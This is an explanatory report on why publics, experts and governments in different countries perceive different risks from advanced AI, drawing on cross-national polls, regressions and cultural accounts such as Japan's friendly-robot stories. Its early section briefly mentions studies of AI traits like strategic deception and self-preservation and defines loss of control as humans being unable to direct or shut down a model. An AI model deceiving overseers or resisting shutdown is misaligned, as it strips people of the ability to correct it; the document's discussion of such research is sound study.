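# Explanations for national differences in perceived risk from advanced AI

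## What differs between countries, and what each explanation predicts

Publics, experts and governments disagree about how dangerous advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is, and much of the disagreement is between countries. In 2026 the British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about whether AI would make society better or worse, and Nigerians were the most optimistic, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. Among other differences, Americans are far richer than Nigerians and grew up watching different films, and most of the leading AI companies are based in the United States. There is no agreement on which of these differences produces the gap.

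### Loss of control and other worries

The poll question measured a general mood. A more specific fear is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Definitions differ on borderline cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts, defines loss of control as systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining it extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), has a broader definition that also covers cases where humans can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases in which people passively hand over control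 and no machine resists them. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed the literature and found no agreed definition that a policymaker could use.

The evidence is also unsettled. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 experimental studies of traits that could lead to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged the danger "weakly plausible", a grade that reflects the quality and direction of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. Their main criticism was that artificial test settings may reveal little about real use. The systems tested also date from mid-2025 or earlier. Because the evidence does not compel one answer, countries can disagree without being badly informed, and wealth, habit and self-interest can influence their judgement.

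Worry about jobs, privacy or misinformation is different from fear of losing control of AI, since a program that replaces a clerk does what its owner wants. The first kind of worry can be much more common. YouGov's *English speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* covers nine Western countries in August 2025. The share of people who expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates ranged from 45% to 66% across these countries, while the share who put robots or AI among the three likeliest causes of human extinction ranged from 9% to 16%. The second figure probably understates fear of losing control, because extinction is a more extreme outcome. Most studies don't measure this fear. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full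 range of human abilities, almost absent from them. Only about a tenth of the studies compared countries.

### Four levels of concern

The question "Is China worried about AI?" can be about what the public thinks, what experts believe, what officials say, or what the state gives up to reduce the risk. Stated concern, meaning what the public, experts or a government say about a danger, may differ from what they believe or do.

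Public surveys are the easiest evidence to get, but they are also the easiest to misread. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into action. Results also shift with question wording and with acquiescence bias, the tendency of some respondents to say yes or "likely" whatever the question. This bias can make a nation look unusually hopeful and unusually frightened in the same survey.

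AI experts need not share the views of the public in their country. Dreksler and colleagues note that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than people in Western countries. Yet *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) found that researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a median probability of 10% to AI causing human extinction, compared with 5% for those who studied in North America or Europe. Many Asian graduates work abroad, so the 10% figure does not describe opinion inside Asian laboratories. By contrast, interview participants in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) who knew the Chinese research community reported widespread scepticism there about an intelligence explosion, the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself.

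Governments can issue official statements easily, and they write some of them for foreign readers. Costly measures are better evidence of what a government believes. These are actions against a danger that a state would be unlikely to take if it did not believe in the danger, such as restricting its own companies. Scholars of international relations have a similar concept, the costly signal, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines as a statement or action that will bring the sender political, reputational or monetary losses if it backs down. A government sends a signal to convince somebody, but a costly measure can be evidence of its beliefs even when it isn't meant to convince anyone.

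The burden that a state's AI rules place on companies does not by itself show which danger the state is worried about. In September 2025 Chinese standards bodies advised developers, in a non-binding framework, to keep the final decision in human hands. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, report that China's binding AI rules have so far come mainly from the wish to control politically sensitive content. Those rules burden Chinese companies, but they are evidence of concern about political content rather than about humans losing control of AI.

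A country can rank high on one level and low on another. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical regulatory proposals in December 2025. The preference for safety over innovation was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. American policy at the time stressed innovation and left much to the market. Of the approaches compared in the study, it was the furthest from what the public wanted, including in the United States. An explanation of why Americans worry would therefore have wrongly predicted their government's policy.

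### Eight explanations

Eight explanations for these national differences are in circulation. In *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension*, Frimpong (2024) sorts the causes into political, economic and cultural ones, which leaves little room for a country's place in the race to build AI or for the people who spread warnings between countries.

The simplest explanation is distance from frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable AI systems at a given time. Few countries have one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes about 65% of the notable AI models of 2024 to the United States and about 24% to China. People near the laboratories see new systems early and hear the engineers' fears first-hand, so this explanation predicts that they will worry more.

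Economic development is the explanation with the most survey data behind it. Surveys find that people in poorer and middle-income countries accept and trust AI more than people in richer countries do (an emerging-economy premium). The Economics Observatory relays three possible reasons. People in poorer countries may hope that AI will let their countries leapfrog stages of development, workers in richer countries may know more about the technology and its dangers, and current AI automates the kind of service work that rich countries have more of. Two of these reasons concern livelihoods, so the explanation could account for general attitudes toward AI and still have little to do with fears of losing control of it.

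The stories people grow up with may also explain some of the differences between countries. Many American and British films show machines turning on their makers, while Japanese comics have many friendly robots. People raised on those films may find it easier to picture the danger when they are warned about runaway AI.

Regulatory tradition influences officials more than the public. Under the precautionary principle, regulators should not delay protective measures just because harm is not fully proven, while under the proactionary principle, they should let innovation go ahead unless harm is shown, and should count the benefits lost by restricting it. A government that has long applied the precautionary principle to food and chemicals will probably find it natural to act on an unproven danger from AI.

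State ideology can lower the perceived risk from AI. Developmentalism, for instance, holds that economic and technological development is the state's first task, so officials who accept it will tend to see delay as the danger.

Regime security, a government's concern for its own hold on power rather than the country's safety, gives a less clear prediction. Sheehan and Singer observe that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the Chinese Communist Party's control, which gives the party a reason to fear it. But rulers who firmly control their companies may assume they can control AI too. Unless someone specifies which effect is stronger, the explanation is consistent with any level of perceived risk.

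The AI safety community consists of the researchers, organisations and funders who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Many of them came out of two overlapping movements. Effective altruism took shape in Oxford around 2010 among people who wanted to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Many of them concluded that preventing human extinction was among the best ways to do so. The rationalist movement formed around English-language blogs on probability and clear thinking, especially LessWrong, whose founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was already warning about machines smarter than people. Both movements are strongest in the San Francisco Bay Area and southern England. Under this explanation, concern about advanced AI spreads to the places where their members go. Political scientists would look for an epistemic community, which is a network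 of recognised experts, often from several countries, who share beliefs about causes and press them on policymakers.

Some evidence from experts supports this. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI specialists had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, researchers who had thought a lot about extinction gave it a median probability of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little about it. But people who are already worried may think about it more.

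The last explanation is motivated dismissal, which means rejecting a warning because accepting it would hurt one's interests, whatever the evidence. A country that is behind in AI has a motive to do this because, if it accepted the warnings, it might have to stop before it caught up. Such dismissal often comes with the charge of ladder-kicking, which is that those already ahead use rules or warnings to stop others from following. The charge may be sincere, and it may be correct. The explanation's weakness is that countries in the lead also have a motive to dismiss the danger, since they would lose sales and power if they had to stop.

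| Explanation | Causal mechanism | Where concern should be highest | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the leading laboratories | People nearby see new systems early and hear engineers' fears | United States, then China | Equal concern far from any frontier laboratory; little concern in China |
| Economic development | Poorer countries expect growth, richer ones expect disruption | Rich countries of every kind | Wide gaps between equally rich countries |
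| Stories about machines | Familiar plots make runaway AI easy to imagine | United States, Britain and heavy consumers of their films | Similar concern where the stories are opposite |
| Regulatory tradition | Officials treat AI as they treated earlier hazards | European Union | Exemptions for frontier AI in a precautionary system |
| State ideology | Doctrine presents technology as progress | States without a developmentalist doctrine | Costly measures by a government that still holds the doctrine |
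| Regime security | Rulers put threats to their own power first | Authoritarian governments, mostly over political content | Costly measures against loss of control that do nothing for the rulers' power |
| Reach of the AI safety community | Its members persuade experts, journalists and officials | United States and Britain | Concern that arises without contact with the community |
| Interest of countries that are behind | Accepting the danger would mean giving up the chase | Leaders, and countries with no AI industry to protect | A follower that restricts its own companies |

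### Why the explanations are hard to separate

Six of the eight explanations in the table are consistent with Americans being worried about AI. The United States is rich and democratic, has most of the frontier laboratories, exports films about robots, has the largest AI safety community, and has no official doctrine that makes development the state's top priority. Regulatory tradition predicts less worry, and regime security predicts little about a democracy. So even a good measurement of American worry hardly helps to choose among the six.

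When possible causes occur together, they are confounded, and nobody can tell which one is responsible. Countries that have some of these causes without the others are therefore the most useful to compare. Singapore is wealthy and strongly optimistic about AI, which counts against the explanation that higher incomes make people more worried. China has frontier laboratories, but its incomes and politics differ from those of the United States.

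There are not many such countries, and arithmetic limits what statistics can do with them. Suppose that a country's concern is a baseline plus eight weighted causes:

concern = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₈x₈

The equation has nine unknown numbers, a and the eight weights. Lundgren and Tallberg's seven countries supply only seven equations, so infinitely many sets of weights can fit the data equally well. Public First's 15 countries would provide only six more observations than unknowns. Interviewing more people in each country does not help, because 14,239 respondents in seven countries still give only seven equations. Countries are also not independent of one another, because films, news and activists cross borders.

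Comparing individuals can also mislead. In Lundgren and Tallberg's data, people in the richer countries lean more strongly towards safety than people in India or China, but respondents with high education, high income and professional jobs lean towards it less strongly than everyone else. Greater caution among rich people therefore does not appear to explain why the richer countries are more cautious.

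Looking at change within one country avoids some of these problems. Suppose a government that had warned of runaway AI drops the subject within a year, while national income, culture and the films people watch have barely changed. The cause must be another change, such as a new leader, different advisers, or a domestic company suddenly gaining a chance to catch up. Patell and Guest (2026) make a related point in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which discusses whether rivals could trust American promises on AI. They write that formal models of signalling usually assume a state's aims stay fixed, but real aims can swing widely as personnel change and as the same people change their minds.

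The test has limits. A new minister may arrive in the same month as an alarming new model, making their effects hard to separate. Comparing other countries at the time helps, since a rise in concern that occurs everywhere at once needs no domestic cause. A slow-moving factor such as culture may also set a country's starting level of concern, even if it cannot explain when that level changes. Applying the test to public opinion requires asking the same question year after year, and Dreksler and colleagues found a lack of high-quality tracking surveys. Governments leave dated speeches, budgets and laws, so the test works better on what officials say and do than on what their citizens feel.

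## Surveys across countries: richer publics are less optimistic about AI

Most comparisons of national attitudes to AI draw on a few large polls, which ask rather different questions. Ipsos, a French polling company, runs a yearly AI Monitor in which people agree or disagree with short statements. In 2025 it surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compendium from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reports that 59% agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% in 2024, but 52% also agreed that these products make them nervous. Southeast Asians were among the most hopeful, while North Americans and Europeans tended to be less excited and more nervous.

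A survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG covered more countries, questioning 48,340 adults in 47 countries online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. One of its main measures was trust, defined as willingness to rely on an AI system's output and to share information with the system. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey et al., 2025) reports that 57% of people in emerging economies trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies. Researchers who write about an emerging-economy premium usually mean this gap.

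The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. It surveyed 5,023 Americans in June 2025 and 28,333 adults in 24 other countries from January to April. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that, across the 25 countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited and a median of 16% were more excited than concerned.

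The newest survey is Public First's 15-country poll of June 2026. GZERO Media reports that just over a third of respondents put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society, followed by the French, British and Germans. Nigerians were the most optimistic, followed by the Vietnamese, Indians and Brazilians.

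### The income pattern and its exceptions

The Economics Observatory compared an earlier wave of Ipsos data with national income. In every country with a GDP per person below about $36,000 after adjusting for local prices (roughly the level of Malaysia or Chile), people expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI. The most cautious countries were all richer than that. Singapore was an exception, being both very rich and very optimistic.

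Singapore is one of five advanced economies where Gillespie and colleagues find comparatively high trust and acceptance, along with Israel, Norway, Switzerland and Latvia. But the Economics Observatory puts Norway and Switzerland among the most cautious countries, so a country's position can depend on the question asked. Among emerging economies, Gillespie and colleagues find that China, India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates show the premium most strongly. The last two count as emerging in the International Monetary Fund's classification, but the World Bank classes both as high-income. The Emirates are also richer than much of Europe, so poverty can't explain Emiratis' trust in AI.

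Pew's figures fit the income pattern poorly. Of its 25 countries, the World Bank classes 16 as high-income and nine as middle-income. The median share of people mainly concerned about AI is 36% in the high-income group and 31% in the middle-income group, while excitement is about 16% in both. Within the high-income group, concern runs from 16% in South Korea to 50% in the United States and Italy, a wider range than in the middle-income group. In Brazil, one of the most hopeful countries in Public First's poll, 48% were mainly concerned in Pew's, just below the share in Australia.

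The premium is much larger in one survey than in the other, probably in part because the surveys asked different questions and reached people in different ways. A person can trust AI and also be concerned about it. Pew interviewed people face to face in Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Turkey, so it could reach people who are never online. Melbourne and KPMG used online panels everywhere. Stanford HAI warns that the panel in Nigeria was more urban and more educated than the population.

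That skew makes the samples more favourable to AI. Poushter and colleagues found that people with less education are generally more concerned than excited, and that people who use the internet almost constantly are more likely than others to be mainly excited. An online panel in the Netherlands can resemble the Dutch public, since nearly everyone there is online. In a country where many people are not, an online panel selects the people most likely to be enthusiastic. Gillespie and colleagues found that the gap between emerging and advanced economies persists after they control for age and education. These controls help, but two Nigerians of the same age and education may still differ in whether they live in Lagos or a village and whether they have a computer.

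Pew's approach has a different difficulty. In India, 19% were mainly concerned about AI, 16% were mainly excited and 39% were equally concerned and excited. The rest, just over a quarter, gave none of these answers. Only 14% of Indians had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 47% of Americans. Across the 25 countries, this awareness is strongly correlated with GDP per person (0.81). Among Indians who chose an answer, about 26% were mainly concerned. That is still half the American level, but India ranks near the bottom of the table partly because so many people had no opinion.

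### What might explain the gap

A study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries found that those in more developed countries were less optimistic about AI's economic impact. The Economics Observatory relays three possible reasons, which concern leapfrogging, knowledge and the mix of occupations. It describes these conjectures as hard to test, but other surveys offer some evidence on each.

The best-supported explanation is that people in poorer countries hope AI will help their country skip stages of development. Gillespie and colleagues favour a version of this, in which AI offers people in emerging economies more relative to what they already have. Those people also report more benefits from AI, and half of them think the benefits outweigh the risks, against 38% in advanced economies. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* also connects excitement about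 AI to the economic outlook. According to Policy Magazine's *Ipsos Global Survey*, people in emerging economies think of better access to health care, banking and public services, while people in rich ones think of lost jobs, biased algorithms and disinformation.

Hope of this kind could also explain attitudes in some rich countries, if people's views depend on whether they expect to gain from AI. According to Stanford HAI, more than 60% of respondents in Japan and South Korea expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, as did similar majorities in India, Mexico and Nigeria. In the United States and Canada, 67% and 68% expected it to eliminate jobs. Japan and South Korea are rich, and both are well below the median for concern in Pew's survey. Singaporeans are also more positive than most about AI's effect on jobs. Expected job losses therefore seem to track national attitudes to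 AI more closely than income does. But these expectations may partly reflect those attitudes, since people who already dislike AI will readily believe that it destroys jobs.

The occupational explanation is that people in richer countries are less optimistic mainly because AI can now do office work such as writing and translating. If so, people in those occupations should be more worried than their neighbours. Lundgren and Tallberg, whose seven-country experiment compared proposals for regulating AI, found no significant relation between a person's occupation and support for regulation. This is weak evidence against the explanation, since their question wasn't about jobs and a broad occupational category can include both translators and surgeons. People in other occupations may also share the worry nationally. Plumbers, for example, may worry because their children want to work in offices.

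Evidence from within countries counts against the idea that people in richer countries worry more because they know more about AI and its dangers. If that were right, the best informed people in each country should worry most. But Pew's heaviest internet users are better informed about AI than other people, and more excited about it. In the Melbourne and KPMG data, AI literacy goes with greater trust, and people in emerging economies report more of it. Half of the people in emerging economies have had some training in AI, compared with a third in advanced economies, and 80% use AI regularly, compared with 58%. The online panels probably inflate the emerging-economy figures, because other data in Stanford HAI's compendium show adoption in the whole population rising with GDP per person. Even so, it is difficult to find a group that has become more fearful through familiarity with AI. AI safety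 researchers may be one, but they are too few to affect a national poll.

Trust in government is the remaining possible explanation, and it accounts for Singapore best. Ipsos asked people whether they trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. In Singapore 81% did, in Indonesia 76%, and in the United States 31%, the lowest share in the survey. Pew found a similar pattern with different wording. In India and Israel, where concern is low, 89% and 72% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In Greece, where concern is high, 22% did. People who expect the state to step in when something goes wrong have less reason to be nervous about AI.

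But liking AI may also make people trust those who regulate it. Poushter and colleagues report that enthusiasm for AI and trust in one's own country to regulate it tend to go together, which is consistent with influence in either direction. Trust also depends partly on party loyalty. In March 2025, two months after a Republican president took office, 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. Trust may affect how relaxed people feel about AI without changing what they want done about it, since Lundgren and Tallberg found that trust in government made no difference to whether people wanted AI regulated.

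Attitudes to AI have changed quickly, while all of these causes except trust in government change slowly. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany and 10 in France, according to Stanford HAI, though neither country's wealth changed much. Public First's figures for the United States and Britain fell. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that the balance of positive over negative feeling in the United States fell from strongly positive to barely positive in two years. Among Britons aged 18 to 24, the balance fell from 62% in 2023 to 46% in 2026. Income may help set a country's initial level of optimism, but something else caused these rapid changes.

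### Democracy and the emerging-economy premium

Saudi Arabia and the Emirates are rich and trust AI, and neither is a democracy. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, tested whether that is a coincidence. They took the national averages from the Melbourne and KPMG survey and matched them with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which scores countries from 0 to 10 on elections, civil liberties and similar matters. They then fitted a line through the 47 countries:

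acceptance = a + b × democracy + controls

The coefficient b is the difference in acceptance that goes with one extra point of democracy. Adding controls means comparing countries that are alike in other national characteristics. The first set of controls was the share of women, average age, four levels of education and GDP per person. The second was AI literacy, which covered how much people said they knew about AI, how well they thought they could use it and whether they had any training.

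| Controls in the regression | Democracy coefficient | Share of the variation between countries that the regression accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.133 | 49% |
| Population, education and GDP | −0.066 | 78% |
| AI literacy | −0.034 | 88% |
| Both sets | −0.046 | 92% |

Acceptance of AI is lower in more democratic countries in every version of the analysis. Without controls, a country that scores one standard deviation higher on democracy scores 0.70 standard deviations lower on acceptance. Controlling for income, education and AI literacy reduces this difference to 0.24, about a third of its original size.

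Kiss and Rosa-García also found that emerging economies scored 0.514 points higher on acceptance of AI than advanced ones. Adding democracy to the regression reduced this premium by 35%, to 0.335. They report reductions of 35 to 40% across their outcomes, which also include trust in AI and a rating of how trustworthy it is. With all the controls added, the premium in acceptance fell to 0.070, too small to distinguish from zero.

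The same table can be read as showing that democracy explains a third of the premium or that being an emerging economy explains almost half of the democracy effect. Democracy's coefficient falls by 47%, from −0.133 to −0.071, when emerging status is added to the regression. The two characteristics overlap, and the regression divides the shared part between them according to the few countries that have one without the other. When Kiss and Rosa-García reclassified just Hungary, Poland and Romania as advanced in a check, the share of the premium in acceptance that democracy accounts for fell from 35% to 29%.

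The full regression estimates 12 numbers from 47 countries, fewer than four countries for each. With so few countries, the democracy coefficient of −0.046 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.08 to −0.01, so the true association could be nearly twice as strong or close to zero. Kiss and Rosa-García acknowledge that having 47 countries limits how many controls they can add without overfitting, or mistaking chance patterns in the data for lasting ones. The 48,340 interviews do not remove this limit, because the regression uses only the 47 national averages.

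Another problem with the literacy controls is that they come from the same respondents as the answers on acceptance. If people in some countries answer everything more positively, they will report both understanding AI and accepting it. This may partly explain why adding three literacy measures raises the explained share from 49% to 88%. Controlling for literacy could then usefully remove this tendency to answer positively. But it could also remove a real effect, if less democratic governments promote AI in schools and workplaces and people come to accept it for that reason.

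Some objections to the finding fail. Four authoritarian countries (China, Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Egypt) are outliers, but excluding them makes the democracy coefficient larger. The relationship also holds with two other democracy indices. Democracy scores from 2017 give similar results, so the spread of AI since then cannot have created the pattern by weakening democracies. Some older difference between countries could still have produced both their politics and their attitudes to technology.

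Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that democracy could matter because people used to unexplained decisions from officials may mind less when a machine gives no reasons. Deference to authority could have the same effect. They also cite Pham, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025), who surveyed 4,004 people in eight European countries. People in the flawed democracies trusted government more and were more positive about AI than people in the full democracies, but they did not trust AI products more. In authoritarian states, surveys may overstate optimism where the government promotes AI, because some people may not want to tell a stranger that they dislike it.

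### Do poorer countries worry less about losing control?

None of these measures is about loss of control. A person can trust a chatbot with a tax question and still believe that developers will one day lose control of AI.

In a poll about expectations for 2023, Ipsos asked 24,471 adults in 34 countries how likely various events were that year, including a rogue AI program causing havoc around the world and being hard to shut down. On average, 27% thought this likely, almost the same as the year before. The World Economic Forum's *Here's which countries are fearful of AI* (2023) reports much higher levels of concern in India, Indonesia and China. People in all three countries are unusually excited by AI or trusting of it. Taken at face value, the poll nearly reverses the income pattern.

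But this kind of question is open to acquiescence bias. Some people call everything "likely" out of politeness, and others do so because they are tired and clicking through a long list.

A little arithmetic shows how much damage this can do. Suppose that a share y of a country's respondents call everything likely, and that a share p of the others really expect a rogue AI. Then

share answering "likely" = y + (1 − y) × p

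Suppose p is 15% in two countries, but 5% of people in the first say yes to everything and 40% do in the second. The poll will show 19% expecting a rogue AI in the first country and 49% in the second, a gap of 30 points between publics with identical beliefs. Pollsters can roughly check for this by also asking about an event that hardly anyone has good grounds to expect, such as a visit from aliens within the year. A country's figure for rogue AI is informative only to the extent that it exceeds its figure for aliens.

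The one-year horizon is another weakness, because many of the people most worried about loss of control expected it after 2023 and would have had to answer "unlikely".

Acquiescence also affects the surveys that find more optimism. In Ipsos's AI Monitor, a respondent who agrees with every statement is counted as finding AI beneficial, exciting and frightening. Between 2024 and 2025, nervousness in India rose by 14 percentage points, the most of any country, yet excitement rose by two points instead of falling. Forced-choice questions avoid this problem, and Pew's forced-choice question shows the smallest difference between rich and poor countries. But acquiescence cannot fully explain the national differences. When Lundgren and Tallberg made people choose between policies, Indians and Chinese still showed the weakest preference for safety. When they asked people whether they agreed that AI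 requires regulation, a format that encourages acquiescence, Indians and South Africans agreed least.

Ipsos' *Attack of the Drones* (2023) reports a later poll in which 60% of people, on average across 30 countries, were concerned that an AI-based defence system could break free of human control and threaten humanity. Only 43% were confident that their government could respond. The 60% may be higher than the earlier 27% partly because people can be concerned about something without expecting it within twelve months, and because armed machines are frightening for other reasons too. The full report of the poll, *World Affairs* (Bricker, 2023), notes that the Indian sample came from the better-off classes in cities and towns, and Ipsos' findings about India usually leave out the villages, where most Indians live.

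The most recent country-by-country figures on the perceived danger of AI are from the research consultancy GlobeScan, which surveyed 31,960 people online in 33 markets in July and August 2025. Respondents rated a list of global problems, including "the dangers of artificial intelligence", from very serious to not at all serious. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) gives the results for Generation Z, people born from the late 1990s onwards. In both India and the United States, 40% called the dangers very serious, the highest share in the survey. The lowest shares were 12% in Japan and Thailand and 13% in China and Italy.

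Here the income pattern runs backwards. The median is 28% in the 16 middle-income countries and 21% in the 17 high-income markets. Singapore, whose optimism is so hard to explain by income, has 30%, the same as Britain. The ranking also has almost nothing in common with Pew's:

| Country | Adults more concerned than excited (Poushter and colleagues) | Generation Z calling AI's dangers "very serious" (GlobeScan) |
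|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 40% |
| Italy | 50% | 13% |
| Brazil | 48% | 23% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 39% |
| South Africa | 30% | 39% |
| Germany | 29% | 24% |
| Japan | 28% | 12% |
| India | 19% | 40% |
| South Korea | 16% | 21% |

Across the 22 countries in both surveys, the correlation between the two columns is −0.01, so how concerned a country's adults are about AI in daily life does not predict how many of its young people see serious danger.

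Age accounts for some of this, since young people are usually keener on AI than their parents. Chance accounts for more. GlobeScan interviewed about 970 people per market, and only some of them were Generation Z. If there were 200, a result of 40% would have a margin of error of about seven points either way, which is enough to reorder the middle of the table but not to bring Japan level with India. Differences in how people answer surveys may explain some of the rest. Japanese respondents tend to avoid the ends of a scale, such as "very serious", so the figure of 12% may reflect this habit as much as any enthusiasm for AI. Asking about a list of problems also encourages people to call each one serious, which would raise India's figure if that habit is common there.

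It is also unclear which dangers the respondents meant. GlobeScan interprets the answers mainly as worry about work and economic prospects, and mentions American students who booed the former Google chief Eric Schmidt at their graduation. A young Indian looking for a first software job may well have had the same worry. The equal figures for India and the United States count against the claim that people in poorer countries are simply relaxed about AI, but they do not measure fear of losing control of it.

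By June 2026, loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common concerns in Public First's 15-country poll, along with job losses and misuse by bad actors. When explaining their anxiety, many respondents described AI that "takes control". GZERO Media reports these results for all 15 countries combined, and compares countries only on whether AI will make society better or worse. Wording also affects the answers. Policy Magazine notes that 51% of people have confidence in narrow AI, such as translation or spam filters, but that confidence falls when they hear "artificial general intelligence" or "super intelligence". Pollsters could compare countries more reliably by asking each person to pick the worst of several dangers, including loss of control, because people who say yes to everything would still have to choose.

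## Japan and the science-fiction explanation

Japan is a rich country, but its people worry relatively little about AI in most surveys, so national income can't explain their attitudes. A popular alternative explanation is that the Japanese grow up with stories about friendly robots, while people in the West grow up with stories about robots that rebel. Many of the Western stories are about loss of control, so this explanation is more relevant to the fear of losing control of AI than explanations based on jobs or economic growth are.

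### Rebels and helpers

The Western tradition goes back at least to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), in which a scientist creates a living being that turns on him. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921) introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for serf labour, and its robots revolt against the people they serve. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military AI has turned on its makers and started a nuclear war.

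Japan's best-known robot is Astro Boy, a mechanical child who feels emotions and fights crime. Osamu Tezuka drew his adventures from 1951 to 1981. Doraemon, a robotic cat, lives with an ordinary family and gets their young son out of trouble. Wight's *The Battle for the Robot Soul* attributes the contrast with the West to religion. In the Bible, God gives humans dominion over all other living things, so an artificial being with a mind of its own upsets that order. Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, finds spirits in mountains, plants and even manufactured objects, and in Japanese folklore a tool that lasts a hundred years acquires a spirit. Wight concludes that Japan is indifferent to any existential threat from robots.

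The contrast is less clear than this. Western children also have friendly robots such as R2-D2, and Astro Boy's maker sells him to a circus. Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues note in *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (2007) that Japanese comics have good and bad robots as well as good and bad people. A belief in spirits is not necessarily reassuring either. In one medieval Japanese tale, discarded tools come to life and take revenge on the people who threw them out.

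Joichi Ito, a Japanese investor who was then running the MIT Media Lab, adds slavery to the explanation. In *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not*, an essay published by the lab, he argues that slave-owning societies lived in fear of being overthrown by the people they oppressed, and wonders whether this feeds the Western fear of robots. He writes that Japan had a form of slavery, but never on an industrial scale. The idea fits the robot revolt in *R.U.R.*, but is harder to reconcile with Brazil, which received more enslaved Africans than any other country. Brazilians were among the most optimistic people in Public First's poll, although nearly half were mainly concerned in Pew's.

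Frédéric Kaplan, a researcher at Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris, proposed a different explanation in 2004. In a passage that Blair quotes in *Why are humans scared of robots?*, he argues that Westerners understand themselves by comparison with machines. Once they had pumps, for instance, they could think of the heart as a pump. But when a machine takes over a human task, there is less that only humans can do, so new machines both fascinate and frighten Westerners. The Japanese, according to Kaplan, care less about the difference between natural and artificial things, so a capable machine doesn't threaten their sense of what a human is. His theory explains Western anxiety more than Japanese enthusiasm. Syrdal, Nomura and colleagues point out in *Examining the Frankenstein Syndrome* that Kaplan questioned whether the Japanese are more fascinated by technology at all.

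### Do stories cause the fear?

Stories may cause beliefs, so that a child who watches *The Terminator* grows up more afraid of AI than she otherwise would. Alternatively, religion and history may produce both the stories and the beliefs, in which case a Japanese child could watch *The Terminator* without becoming more afraid. Ito and Kaplan lean towards an explanation of this kind. A few popular films could change a country's attitudes only if stories have an effect of their own.

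Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots*, use both kinds of cause. They propose three frameworks for explaining why Asians might accept machines more readily:

- **History.** Early societies in both East and West probably believed that spirits animated the natural world, but over the last 3,000 years Western thinkers came to treat humans as exceptional.
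- **Religion.** Buddhism and Shinto emphasise living alongside other beings. Christianity ranks humans above them, which makes a clever machine an outsider and a rival, both for jobs and for the status of being special.
- **Exposure.** People learn what to think of machines from films and television, where a message can sink in through repetition, and from meeting real ones.

Yam and colleagues think animist beliefs probably encouraged Japan's friendly robot stories, which then reinforced acceptance of robots. They acknowledge that most of these mechanisms are untested.

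The religious part of the explanation is also hard to test. *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008) reports that Japanese robotics researchers often cited Shinto animism as a reason for the country's acceptance of robots, but that none of them admitted to believing in it. A religion can influence people who no longer believe in it, but then it is hard to say what evidence would count against its influence.

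Economics could also be the common cause. By 2000 Japan had ten times as many industrial robots per person as the United States. MacDorman and colleagues write that the Japanese never saw automation as a threat to jobs, because companies retrained workers instead of dismissing them. *Robots of the Rising Sun* (The American Interest, 2010) reports that the government wanted robots to make up for an ageing and shrinking workforce, and that its industry ministry forecast that the robot industry would dominate world markets as Japanese cars once had. People who expect robots to look after them in old age, and don't expect to lose their jobs to them, have good reasons to like robots even without the influence of Shinto or Astro Boy.

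### Do the Japanese like robots more?

Researchers had to check whether Japanese people were especially fond of robots before they could explain why. Bartneck and colleagues gave 467 people from seven countries a questionnaire with 14 statements, such as "I would feel uneasy if robots really had emotions". About half the participants came from universities and the rest from online communities devoted to Aibo, Sony's robot dog. The table gives the average scores from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning a more negative attitude.

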